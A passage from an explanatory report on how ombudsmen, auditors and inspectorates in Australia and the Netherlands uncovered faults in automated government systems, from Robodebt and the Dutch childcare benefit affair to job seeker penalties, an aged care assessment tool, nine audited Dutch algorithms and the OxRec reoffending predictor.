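By then others had pursued the legal question. In March 2017, a month before Glenn's report, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and each one settled only the case before it. In 2019 a university student represented by Victoria Legal Aid challenged the scheme in the Federal Court, and a second recipient brought another case. That September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal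 adviser to the government, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages soon afterwards, and the litigants won late that year. A class action followed. In 2020 the government promised to cancel the debts based on averaging and repay the money.

The Solicitor-General's advice came nearly two and a half years after Glenn's report. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that more than $750 million was recovered from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019. By the measures used for the garnishee orders, the ombudsman confirmed the faults in the letters about 21 months after officers had begun averaging by hand, but he neither discovered nor confirmed that the debts were unlawful.

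### The Dutch families who lost childcare benefit

The Dutch benefits office, part of the tax administration, pays childcare benefit as an advance. Parents must be able to show how many hours of care they used, what it cost and that they paid the bills. In July 2014 the office decided to end the benefit for all parents who used one childminding agency. A fraud team had analysed reports of possible abuse, and inspectors had visited 20 childminders and then the agency. They had found incomplete or inconsistent records but had not established that any particular family was ineligible.

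In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the National Ombudsman about slow decisions on seven objections for three clients. She pointed out that the same thing had happened to all 232 families. Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017) investigated how the office had treated the whole group for their report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"). They compared the office's letters with the legal procedure, questioned officials and used evidence from the lawyer and the childminding agency.

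By law, the office had to ask parents for evidence, remind them if it did not arrive, and suspend payments only if it had a concrete reason for suspicion. It could end the benefit once it had established that a family was not entitled to it. Instead, it entered the termination in its computer system on 9 July, told parents on 15 July and asked for evidence on 21 July. It sent no reminder and gave nobody a second chance to supply missing papers. The office said it had wanted to prevent parents from fabricating evidence. The ombudsman did not accept this, because someone could forge a document at any stage.

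Most parents could not afford childcare without the benefit. The office then treated their unpaid autumn bills as a reason to reclaim what it had paid from January to August. Its letters did not say which documents were missing, which made it hard to object. Parents still filed 390 objections, and the office missed the legal deadline for 160 of them, by an average of 18 months. By November 2016 it had decided 344 objections and upheld 51 per cent of those.

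Little of this was automated. Officials chose the agency and decided to stop the payments, so the termination was not an automated decision in the sense used for Robodebt. But the computer system rejected new applications starting on 1 September 2014, because it had that date on file as the end of the old entitlement. The office said that it would have accepted applications from 2 September and assessed them by hand, though it had deliberately not told parents this. The lawyer disputed that it would have accepted them. Elsewhere in the childcare benefit system, software gave applications a risk score to select them for checks, a practice that the Dutch data protection authority later investigated.

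The ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, reported in August 2017 that the office had acted disproportionately and had not followed the legal procedure. He recommended that it follow that procedure in future, tell parents exactly which evidence was missing, apologise and offer compensation to those harmed, and review rejected objections. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, had already condemned the office's procedure in one family's case in March. The ombudsman therefore confirmed the legal fault, about three years after the first wrong decisions, and showed that it had affected the whole group.

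### Why the Dutch affair continued

The benefits office had already agreed to give up this way of stopping payments and to review its methods. It still had to repair the damage and find out who else had been harmed. In September 2017 officials wrote a memo for the state secretary, the junior minister responsible for the office, about the legal consequences of an apology (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang*, 2017). The tax administration replied formally to the ombudsman in November, but in April 2018 he was still asking about apologies and the number of objections (reply in Belastingdienst, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, 2018).

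Van Zutphen had told the benefits office in his report that promising to do better was not enough, but he had no power to make it pay. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that after another Council of State ruling he again asked State Secretary Menno Snel to find a solution for the families, and now put their number at 235. During the investigation, the benefits office could neither confirm nor deny the number of families it had cut off, so the report relied on the childminding agency's count.

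The investigation's limited scope also mattered. Van Zutphen saw part of a pattern. In 2016 he had reported on a similarly harsh approach, which had left 3,745 families waiting three to six months for another child benefit in 2015. He called the resemblance worrying. But none of the four recommendations asked the benefits office to look for other groups of parents whose childcare benefit it had stopped in the same way. The later parliamentary inquiry covered a much larger group. Many of them had been in trouble since the early 2010s, some with repayment demands of tens of thousands of euros.

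Members of parliament and journalists continued to pursue the affair. In 2017 the MP Pieter Omtzigt was asking questions about stopped payments, and the tax administration's reply to the ombudsman reached parliament with a letter from Snel (2017). Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered more about the affair. During a debate in the 2018–2019 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, one member said that the apology had taken five years, six sets of parliamentary questions and reports by two ombudsmen.

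Until October 2019, parents who had failed to pay a small part of their childcare costs could be required to repay the entire benefit. The Council of State had long accepted this interpretation of the law, which was behind many of the large repayments. It abandoned the interpretation 26 months after the ombudsman's report, and the benefits office then had to consider whether a repayment was proportionate. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

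### From individual complaints to a systemic fault

Complaints helped both ombudsmen see what people had experienced. Anyone who reads a letter can see that it lacks a phone number, and it is easy to tell when a decision is overdue. But finding a fault that affects a whole scheme requires asking questions that individual complainants rarely ask.

One question is whether the agency has legal authority for a practice it applies to everyone. The Dutch investigators answered this by comparing the dates of the office's letters with the steps set out in the law. In Australia, answering it would have required an independent lawyer or a tribunal, but the answer would have applied to every debt based only on an average, including those of people who had not complained. It would also have applied to averaged debts that happened to be correct, because the department still lacked proof of them.

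An ombudsman also needs to know how many other people are in the same position as those who complained. Glenn knew that the department had sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the automated scheme in 2016, hundreds of times the number who complained to his office, but he did not report how many of those debts were based on averages. The Dutch ombudsman expanded a complaint about three clients into an investigation of 232 families, but did not establish how many families outside that agency had lost their benefit in the same way.

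When a calculation is at fault, the ombudsman can have it redone with better data. Glenn suggested that the department test a "sizeable sample" of debts, including those of people who had not responded. His office could have required this test before declaring the debts accurate. Staff would have drawn debts at random, asked the department to get payroll records from employers and recalculated each debt by fortnight. With complete records for 200 debts, the office could have estimated the share of wrong debts to within about seven percentage points. Missing records would have made the estimate less precise, but they would also have shown how often the department was claiming money it could not prove was owed.

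Glenn's office reported within three months, and it had reasons to work quickly. People were still receiving confusing letters, and a full legal inquiry could have delayed the improvements. But the office could have examined legality later. According to the department official's account of the January meeting, the ombudsman's staff planned a preliminary report within weeks, followed by work on specific topics.

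The Royal Commission proposed legally requiring officials to assist the ombudsman, strengthening the ombudsman's power to obtain information, and keeping a log of the ombudsman's communications with an agency during an own-motion investigation. It separately suggested a body to audit automated decisions. A duty to assist might have revealed the instructions behind the 2014 advice, but the ombudsman would still have had to decide to pursue the legal question, which his staff had written down four days before the investigation formally began.

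## Investigating a system in use: job seeker penalties and aged care in Australia

In 2025 and 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, by then Iain Anderson, reported on two automated systems that agencies were still running. One penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs, and its software kept cancelling benefits automatically after parliament changed the law. The other decides how much care older people can get at home. Anderson found the cancellations unlawful, a conclusion his office had not reached about Robodebt. He also criticised the aged care tool but did not check whether its results were right.

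### From a missed appointment to a cancelled benefit

Australians who claim unemployment benefit usually have to complete tasks in return, such as applying for a minimum number of jobs. For most of them, a government contractor, called a provider, sets these tasks and records whether they have done them. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, is the system of rules and software for penalising people who have not done them. The employment department is responsible for the policy, and the benefits agency, Services Australia, imposes the financial penalties.

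The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the penalties build up. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment, and if it considers the person capable of the tasks, the person enters the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third ends the payment, and the person has to reapply and wait four weeks. In 2025 the standard payment started at $715 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at $978.

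Before a cancellation, an officer at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. An officer who was not satisfied recorded the failure in the computer system, and the software immediately cancelled the payment.

Until 8 April 2022, the Social Security (Administration) Act said that the department's head, the secretary, "must" impose the penalty in these circumstances. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may". Officers still had to consider the excuse, but they also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment and turns up later that day. That person has still failed to comply, but an officer might reasonably decide that four weeks without money is too harsh.

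Neither the software nor the officers' procedures changed. Recording a failure still cancelled the payment, and officers did not consider whether to cancel it. As with the garnishee orders in New South Wales, nobody made the choice the law required, although here an official had at least looked at each case.

Automation was not unlawful in itself, because social security law lets the secretary use computer programs to make decisions. Australian courts have not settled whether a human must personally exercise every discretion. Anderson did not need to answer that question, because neither the officers nor the software had exercised the discretion in this case.

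### How the agencies missed a changed word

The employment department had itself asked for the amendment. It wanted the law to fit existing practice better, including cases where officers cancelled a payment but soon restored it because they had accepted an excuse. It therefore saw no reason to change its procedures.

The department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later told the ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". A year before the law changed, the two teams together had enough information to find the problem.

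Services Australia came even closer. In April 2021 its staff read a draft of the bill, asked for details about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. The employment department then wrote that the bill was supposed to support existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns. When the ombudsman asked how it had resolved its concerns, it could not produce a record of its reasoning.

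Once the amendment was in force, the agencies' quality checks were unlikely to catch the fault. The employment department tested new versions of the software against its business rules, the written instructions for what the software should do. Those rules still called for automatic cancellation, so software that cancelled payments automatically would pass. Services Australia had staff who checked decisions against legislation, but they assumed the automatic step was lawful.

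The employment department was better at finding programming errors. Two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. Fixing those errors caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. A fourth, which had existed since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before their assessments were complete. All four errors made the software do something its designers had not intended. A test for unexpected behaviour could not reveal the automatic cancellations, because the designers had intended them.

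The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the whole computer system in 2025 and found that its logic did not match the law or the policy. Deloitte also found the system increasingly unstable and could not give any assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

### Who noticed first

Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising the employment department on another matter. By then the cancellations had been unlawful for about 17 months.

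The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on the problem. It received draft advice in March 2024, and the secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July. Anderson was unsure whether the secretary should have stopped them as soon as the lawyers raised the risk. But he thought the draft advice had given the department enough certainty to act, and that by waiting it had made job seekers bear the risk of its mistake.

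The department did not announce the pause. Its officers briefed the ombudsman's office almost five months later, on 27 November 2024, and the next day the department mentioned possible errors when it released quarterly statistics. The secretary formally informed the ombudsman on 4 December. The Australian Council of Social Service, a national welfare organisation, publicly demanded a suspension of the whole framework on 3 December and took its concerns to the ombudsman on 6 December. Anderson announced an own-motion investigation on 4 February 2025 and published his first report that August.

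The unlawful cancellations are therefore a confirmed fault. The ombudsman made its finding about three years and four months after the law changed, and 13 months after the department stopped cancelling payments under that provision.

His office would have struggled to find the fault through complaints. Only 985 of these cancellations occurred in 27 months, or about 36 a month across the country. A person who lost a payment would naturally complain that the officer had rejected a good excuse, and few would know that the officer should then have considered a further question. An investigator could have found the fault by comparing the amended law with the software's instructions, but would have needed a reason to look at that provision.

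Anderson's staff added to what the lawyers had noticed by tracing the error through the agencies' emails and showing who had lost money. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the 985 decisions affected 964 people, 46 per cent of whom were First Nations people. First Nations people made up about 16 per cent of those using the providers' services. Almost a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

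These figures do not prove that the software treated First Nations people differently. It cancelled a payment whenever an officer recorded the third failure, so the disparity could have arisen earlier, when providers issued demerits or officers judged excuses. But people with serious difficulties would have benefited most from an officer considering their circumstances before cancelling their payments.

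### The missing Digital Protections Framework

Welfare groups had warned that automated penalties could hurt vulnerable people, and Parliament's 2022 act required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework. This legal instrument was to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. The secretary had still not issued it when Anderson reported in August 2025.

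The employment department had drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported, the secretary decided to wait for a government-wide approach to automated decisions so that the framework would be consistent with it. Anderson accepted that reason, but he thought she should have issued the framework as soon as she reasonably could and revised it later if necessary, even though the act set no deadline. A parliamentary committee had already called for the framework in November 2023, so he confirmed this failure as well.

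It is less clear that the framework would have prevented the unlawful cancellations. It was supposed to require quality assurance for the software, but the department said the draft mostly wrote existing protections into law. Those protections had not exposed the fault. Anderson argued that properly developed safeguards would have lowered the risk, which is plausible if they had included checking the software against the act.

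### Paying people back

The employment department first contacted the affected job seekers on 5 June 2025, 11 months after the pause. It reviewed each cancellation to determine what an officer using the discretion properly would have decided. It offered compensation only to people who would have kept their payment.

By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people. Of these, 604 had received a total of $872,964, an average of about $1,445. That is close to four weeks of benefit at the lowest standard rate, so most of them probably got back little more than the payments they had missed.

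The department argued for reviewing cases one by one because the compensation scheme it used covers actual losses. On this view, a skipped step did not leave someone worse off if an officer would have cancelled their payment anyway. Anderson replied that the government had still taken the money unlawfully, with immediate effects on people who could barely afford necessities. He also objected that people had to produce old information to challenge a refusal, in some cases more than three years after the cancellation. Those who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

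The review also relied on files that often lacked detail: Anderson's staff observed Services Australia's interviews with job seekers and found that providers' notes contained little about people's circumstances. The outcome depended heavily on how willing and able a person was to explain private difficulties to an officer they did not know. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of Services Australia's decisions that someone could not meet the requirements were due to newly disclosed information. A reviewer working from an old file could easily miss circumstances that should have protected someone's payment.

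The letters made matters worse. The first did not tell people when or why the agency had cancelled their payment, and the final one left out the amount of compensation. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that another failure might lead to cancellation.

The employment department had shown the ombudsman's staff drafts of its repayment plan and letters. The staff commented in general terms but declined to endorse the drafts because their investigation was still under way. That left Anderson free to conclude in December that the department's approach was neither fair nor reasonable. He recommended that the department consider people's whole loss, including stress, and help them describe it before deciding what to pay.

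Anderson also looked at how people had reached the Penalty Zone. Reviewers were overturning many of the providers' decisions, but the department had done little to follow this up with the providers. He criticised the automatic suspension of payments after a failure in the Penalty Zone, and suggested giving people five days to make contact or explain themselves before their payments stop.

### The much larger group outside the investigation

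The 985 decisions all fell under section 42AF(2). Another provision, section 42AM, covers people whose payments the agency has suspended and who have been told to "reconnect", for example by attending a new appointment. If they do not reconnect within four weeks, they lose the payment altogether.

The employment department paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, more than two months after the others. In the meantime, another 45 people lost their payments automatically. The department also discovered in late September that the software was counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few.

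The number affected may be far higher than 964. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a September 2025 Guardian article whose headline says more than 300,000 Australians had payments cancelled illegally. Anderson did not adopt that figure or decide whether the section 42AM cancellations were lawful. He wrote that he was aware of the concerns and that the agencies should also apply his recommendations when correcting those errors. Services Australia promised to keep the pauses until it and the employment department were sure that decisions were lawful. The ombudsman had spent ten months on the smaller group, for whom the department had already accepted that something was wrong.

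### An aged care tool that assessors cannot overrule

In aged care, the legal position was almost the reverse. The software left officials no choice, and neither did the law.

An assessor interviews an older person, usually at home, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the person's priority for Support at Home, the government's home care programme. The health department says the tool uses no machine learning, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

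According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called an assessment delegate formally decides the level of support, but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures set out in the rules. In practice the delegate signs what the algorithm has produced, so these decisions count as automated.

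Assessors could previously override the tool. The government removed that power against expert advice, according to the trade publication Aged Care Insite. The current arrangements took effect in November 2025 with a new Aged Care Act, and complaints soon followed. On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

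Critics also doubted the tool's accuracy. It combines 11 established questionnaires, each with its own margin of error, and Aged Care Insite argues that these errors compound. They can also offset each other, as when one answer makes someone seem too healthy and another makes them seem too frail. The risk is greatest for people near the boundary between two funding levels. If the boundary were at 50 points, a score three points too low would move someone who should score 52 to the lower level, but would not affect the level of someone who should score 58. Assessors could not change the level even if they could see it was wrong.

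### From complaints to a finding

By April 2026 families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints. The ombudsman began to investigate, but the scope seemed narrow at first. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that his office was examining the complaints and not the algorithm. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that this approach could miss the central problem. A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission described the investigation as one into the use of the tool.

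Anderson's report of 26 October went well beyond individual complaints. According to EconoTimes, he criticised the lack of any power to replace a result that an assessor considers clinically inappropriate. He also found that the public could not tell from the available information how the answers led to a result, and called the tool a "technological black box". The health department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. One called for plain explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms. The other proposed a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

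Assessors, politicians and campaigners had objected to the missing override and the secrecy for months, so Anderson confirmed these faults rather than discovering them. His confirmation came within a year of the new rules taking effect, much sooner than in the job seekers' case.

But he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong. That would have been difficult, because no law specifies how much help a particular person needs, and experienced assessors may disagree. Two assessors could classify the same people independently, without seeing the algorithm's result. If they agreed on 80 people out of 100, but the algorithm agreed with each of them on only 60, that would be good evidence that the algorithm did worse than a human assessor. Investigators could then check whether it usually gave people too little. If the algorithm also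 agreed with each assessor on about 80, an override would often replace one reasonable judgement with another.

### The health department's defence

The health department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. If assessors could change results freely, two people with the same needs might receive different amounts depending on who visited them. An assessor who had just met a struggling family would find it hard to refuse a higher level, and within a fixed budget that could mean a longer wait for someone else. But consistency is only fair if the method measures needs well, and nobody had shown that the current version did.

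The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it had used to improve the algorithm. This seems to conflict with Senate hearing evidence, reported by the consumer site Aged Care Guide, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. Anderson's answer that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation largely reconciles the two accounts. Testing the questions did not show how well the final rules turned the answers into funding levels.

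Another part of the defence was that wrong results come from what assessors enter. Ryan said this "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Correcting a wrong answer may be enough, but the assessor can do nothing if all the answers are right and the result is still unsuitable.

People can ask for a review. Aged Care Guide reported in mid-2026 that reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. Reviews, like complaints, are not a random sample, so this is not the tool's error rate. The totals also do not separate mistakes in the answers from faults in the algorithm. But among people who persisted, the signed decisions were wrong often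 enough to justify a proper test.

### What changed after the aged care report

Anderson recommended a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The health department only "noted" this, which commits it to nothing, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The best-interests test could cover a great many results, because more help is in almost any frail person's interests. A law limited to clinically inappropriate results, with written reasons required for each change, would address much of the department's concern about consistency.

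The government has promised to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances and expects to open that process in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, which is due to report in the first half of 2027. On 6 October, shortly before Anderson published his findings, the department released information about the funding algorithm. He welcomed the release but was not sure outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

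Members of parliament want to go further. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion and require notices to explain how the tool was used. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek a reassessment. In an interim report in November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the algorithm. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. This claim is stronger than Anderson's, since he had not examined how often the scores were wrong.

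### Two investigations compared

| | Job seeker penalties | Aged care assessments |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the investigation | The employment department's disclosure | Complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups |
| Evidence | Draft laws, emails, testing procedures, case data and observed interviews | The law, public information and the health department's account of its trials |
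| Time from announcement to report | Six months for the first report, ten for the second | About six months |
| Main finding | Cancellations were unlawful and the repayment process was unfair | The department administered the system unreasonably |
| State of the system at the time of the first finding | Cancellations paused 13 months earlier | Still in use |
| Response | Agencies accepted the first report's recommendations; 604 people had received compensation by December 2025 | The department noted the override recommendation; the government promised a review route |

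Anderson's office worked at about the same speed in both cases, but it had a much clearer standard to apply in the job seekers' case. His staff could compare the word "may" in the provision with what the officers and software did. They showed that nobody used the discretion this word gave, which meant that every cancellation under the provision was unlawful, and they could count the decisions without reassessing anyone's circumstances. In aged care, they could show that officials lacked a power and that the public had not been given an explanation, but they would have needed clinical evidence to prove that any particular result was wrong.

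The job seekers' case was also easier because the employment department had already conceded the main point and stopped the cancellations. Anderson could concentrate on how the error had happened and whether the department was correcting it fairly. In March 2025, a month after Anderson announced the investigation, the department's secretary paused two more kinds of penalty. The investigation may have contributed, but the department was also carrying out its own legal and technical reviews.

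The health department conceded much less, and its tool would have been harder to stop. An agency can pause penalties and keep paying people, but older people still need someone to decide how much care they will get. Until there is a replacement or an override, assessors must keep using a tool whose error rate is unknown.

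## Auditing the algorithm: what audit offices and inspectorates found

Audit offices can investigate without first receiving a complaint. In 2022 the Dutch national audit office examined nine government algorithms to see whether agencies had them under control. It found serious weaknesses in six, though it did not establish that any of the six had harmed people. A Dutch inspectorate later examined a single tool more closely. It read the source code and found that the tool had been miscalculating people's risk of reoffending for more than seven years.

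### A common list of questions

Dutch ministries had various guidelines for algorithms but no shared set of basic requirements. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) drew up such a set with experts from inside and outside government, tried it on three algorithms, and published it in January 2021.

The framework covers five aspects of an algorithm. The governance questions cover its purpose, who is responsible for it and what the agency has agreed with suppliers. The model and data questions cover how developers built and tested it, and the privacy questions cover whether the agency handles personal data lawfully. IT controls are the ordinary safeguards of any computer system, such as managed access rights, backups and a record of every change. For ethics, the auditors defined four principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and transparency) and linked them to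 questions in the other parts instead of writing a separate list. The question of whether the data contain bias, for example, also counts towards fairness.

The full list in the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) has 24 questions on model and data alone. One is whether the agency regularly updates the model to match current law. If Australia's employment department had asked itself that in 2022, it might have noticed that its software was still cancelling job seekers' payments under the old wording of the act. Another is how the agency compares the algorithm's input with its output. Without that comparison, a person's file can drop out of the process unnoticed. The auditors found that agencies often relied on error messages instead, and when there were none, took that as proof that everything had worked.

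### How the auditors chose and judged nine systems

The auditors began with the algorithms they had collected for their 2021 report and added examples from research, news coverage, the National Ombudsman and colleagues who audit the ministries every year. From these they picked systems with a large effect on citizens or businesses, and ones they thought agencies were most likely to be using improperly. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies. Because they had deliberately looked for systems likely to have problems, they warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government from the results.

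Every system also had to be in use, so the auditors dropped two of their initial selections. These were a pilot scan for misuse of personal care budgets and the benefits office's risk classification model, which had picked applications for manual checks from 2013 until July 2020. The data protection authority had already called the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Excluding retired systems makes sense if the aim is to get faults repaired, but it left the algorithm with the worst known record out of the nine.

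The auditors then asked each agency what it had done to limit each risk and requested documents as proof. They also interviewed staff and noted what they observed in the interviews. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. For example, the risk would start as high if an agency kept no list of the people who could edit a program. The auditors might lower it if the program ran on a closed system that only two employees could reach.

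Agencies saw the provisional ratings and could send more evidence. The whole team then compared the nine assessments for consistency. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the important elements (the published overview shows 12), even if it always calculated correctly. Auditors could also pass an algorithm without recalculating any of its decisions.

### Three passes and six failures

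| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing agency (CBR) | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Passed | No high risks left |
| Fines collection agency (CJIB) | Matches number plates to names and addresses | Passed | No high risks left |
| Benefits intelligence agency (Inlichtingenbureau) | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | No high risks left |
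| Enterprise agency (RVO) | Sorts applications for Covid business support by risk | Failed | IT controls |
| Benefits office (Toeslagen) | Decides on housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank (SVB) | Assesses applications for the state pension | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias checks, no privacy assessment, IT controls |
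| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed | Supplier agreements, IT controls |
| Identity data office (RvIG) | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Supplier agreements, no privacy assessment, IT controls |

The most common weakness was poor control over who had access, which has little to do with algorithms as such. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without authority could have changed a rule for calculating pensions, and the organisation might not have been able to tell who had done it. The auditors did not report that this had happened. They had been criticising the government's IT controls for years.

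The police failed for reasons more closely related to the algorithm. Their Crime Anticipation System learns from past crime and predicts which areas need attention in a given week. If officers used to patrol one neighbourhood more than others, they will have recorded more crime there, and the software may direct them there again. The police did not check for this. They had also collected nationality data that they did not use in the calculations. This was the closest the audit came to finding actual harm, because collecting unneeded personal data intrudes on people's privacy even if nobody uses the data.

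The government later defended the system in written answers to members of parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022). It said the crime data came mainly from reports by citizens, so the police's own habits influenced the data less. This is a fair point about burglary, which victims usually report, but a weaker one about drug dealing, which the system also covers and which officers often discover by looking for it.

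The identity data office had outsourced the development and management of its photo checker without clear agreements about the algorithm. It did not know which features the software used and could not verify that it still worked as intended. The auditors warned that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often. The government told parliament that the software checked only whether the head was the right size and centred and the eyes were level, and that an official could overrule it. That makes serious harm less likely, but image software can be worse at locating the eyes in some faces than in others. Only a comparison of rejection rates would have shown whether this software had that problem.

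The justice ministry also disputed the result for the migration directorate because it did not see how a simple search function could be biased. The auditors had not shown that the function was biased, and it had no variables such as nationality that invite discrimination. But a name search may work less well for names that officials have transcribed from another alphabet in several ways, so the ministry would have needed test results to rule out bias.

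The enterprise agency used experience from earlier rounds to improve its risk model for Covid support, but it had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The auditors therefore could not tell whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications. Businesses had some protection because only an official could reject an application, although the software could approve one by itself.

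The audit found six systems with inadequate safeguards but no proven case of an algorithm wronging someone. Most organisations did not check for bias, so the auditors could not rule out that some of the algorithms treated certain groups unfairly.

### What happened to the six

Before the auditors had published, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms during repairs. They said it was, and she accepted their assurance, which was not independent because the officers work for the ministries concerned.

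In letters attached to her reply, some of the organisations rejected all or part of the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to address the risks.

By October 2022, five months after the audit was published, the government had more plans to report than completed fixes. The police were listing further measures they could take, the migration directorate planned to analyse the effects of its search tool, and the interior ministry was working on a common framework for using algorithms. The audit office had promised to follow up its recommendations. Its next broad study, a 2024 count of AI systems, relied on what organisations reported about themselves and did not repeat the tests on the nine algorithms.

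### Rotterdam's warning about its fraud model

Rotterdam's own audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already examined a more dangerous kind of algorithm. From 2017 the city used a machine-learning model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were most likely to be breaking the rules, and officials called in people with high scores for an investigation. *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), which the office published in April 2021, warned that some of the model's data could lead to biased results and that residents could hardly find out whether the model had selected them. The city stopped using the model that year. The Algemene Rekenkamer mentioned the resulting news coverage among the concerns behind its own audit of nine algorithms.

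The Rotterdam auditors identified a risk but did not measure how the model treated different groups. Two years later, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and measured this. They found that it used 315 characteristics, and that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score. The audit had already helped to end the model's use without that proof. It had a much clearer consequence than the national audit, after which all six systems that failed it kept running.

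### The swapped formulas in the probation service

The Dutch justice inspectorate found the most concrete errors in OxRec, the probation service's tool for predicting reoffending. The inspectorate had heard concerns about possible discrimination and chose probation for its first investigation of algorithms, which ran from January to October 2025. Its staff read policy documents and interviewed employees, as the national auditors had done, but they also compared OxRec's source code with the formulas its developers had published in scientific papers.

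OxRec uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, income and drug misuse. Each answer has a weight, a number that raises or lowers the score. The software adds up the weights and uses a formula to convert the total into the percentage chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years. It uses separate formulas for people who have been in prison and people who have not. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30 per cent counts as low, 30 to 50 per cent as medium, and above 50 per cent as high.

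The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) describes three errors in the software:

- The programmers had swapped the two formulas. The software overestimated the risk for people who had not been in prison and underestimated it for those who had.
- The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison.
- The weight for drug misuse was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571, which made the estimated risk of people who misuse drugs too low.

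The first two errors cancelled each other out for short-term prisoners. The software put them in the wrong group, but the swap gave that group the formula these prisoners should have had. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The third error, in the weight for drug misuse, was smaller. In OxRec's statistical model, a weight *w* multiplies the underlying rate of reoffending by *e* to the power *w*. The correct weight multiplies the rate by about 1.77 and the wrong one by about 1.67, so the rate for a person who misuses drugs was roughly 6 per cent too low.

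The inspectors confirmed from the program's version history that all three errors had been there since the service introduced OxRec in 2018. Researchers had validated the mathematical model on Dutch data before that, but nobody had properly tested the software the service then built from it.

### How much difference the errors made

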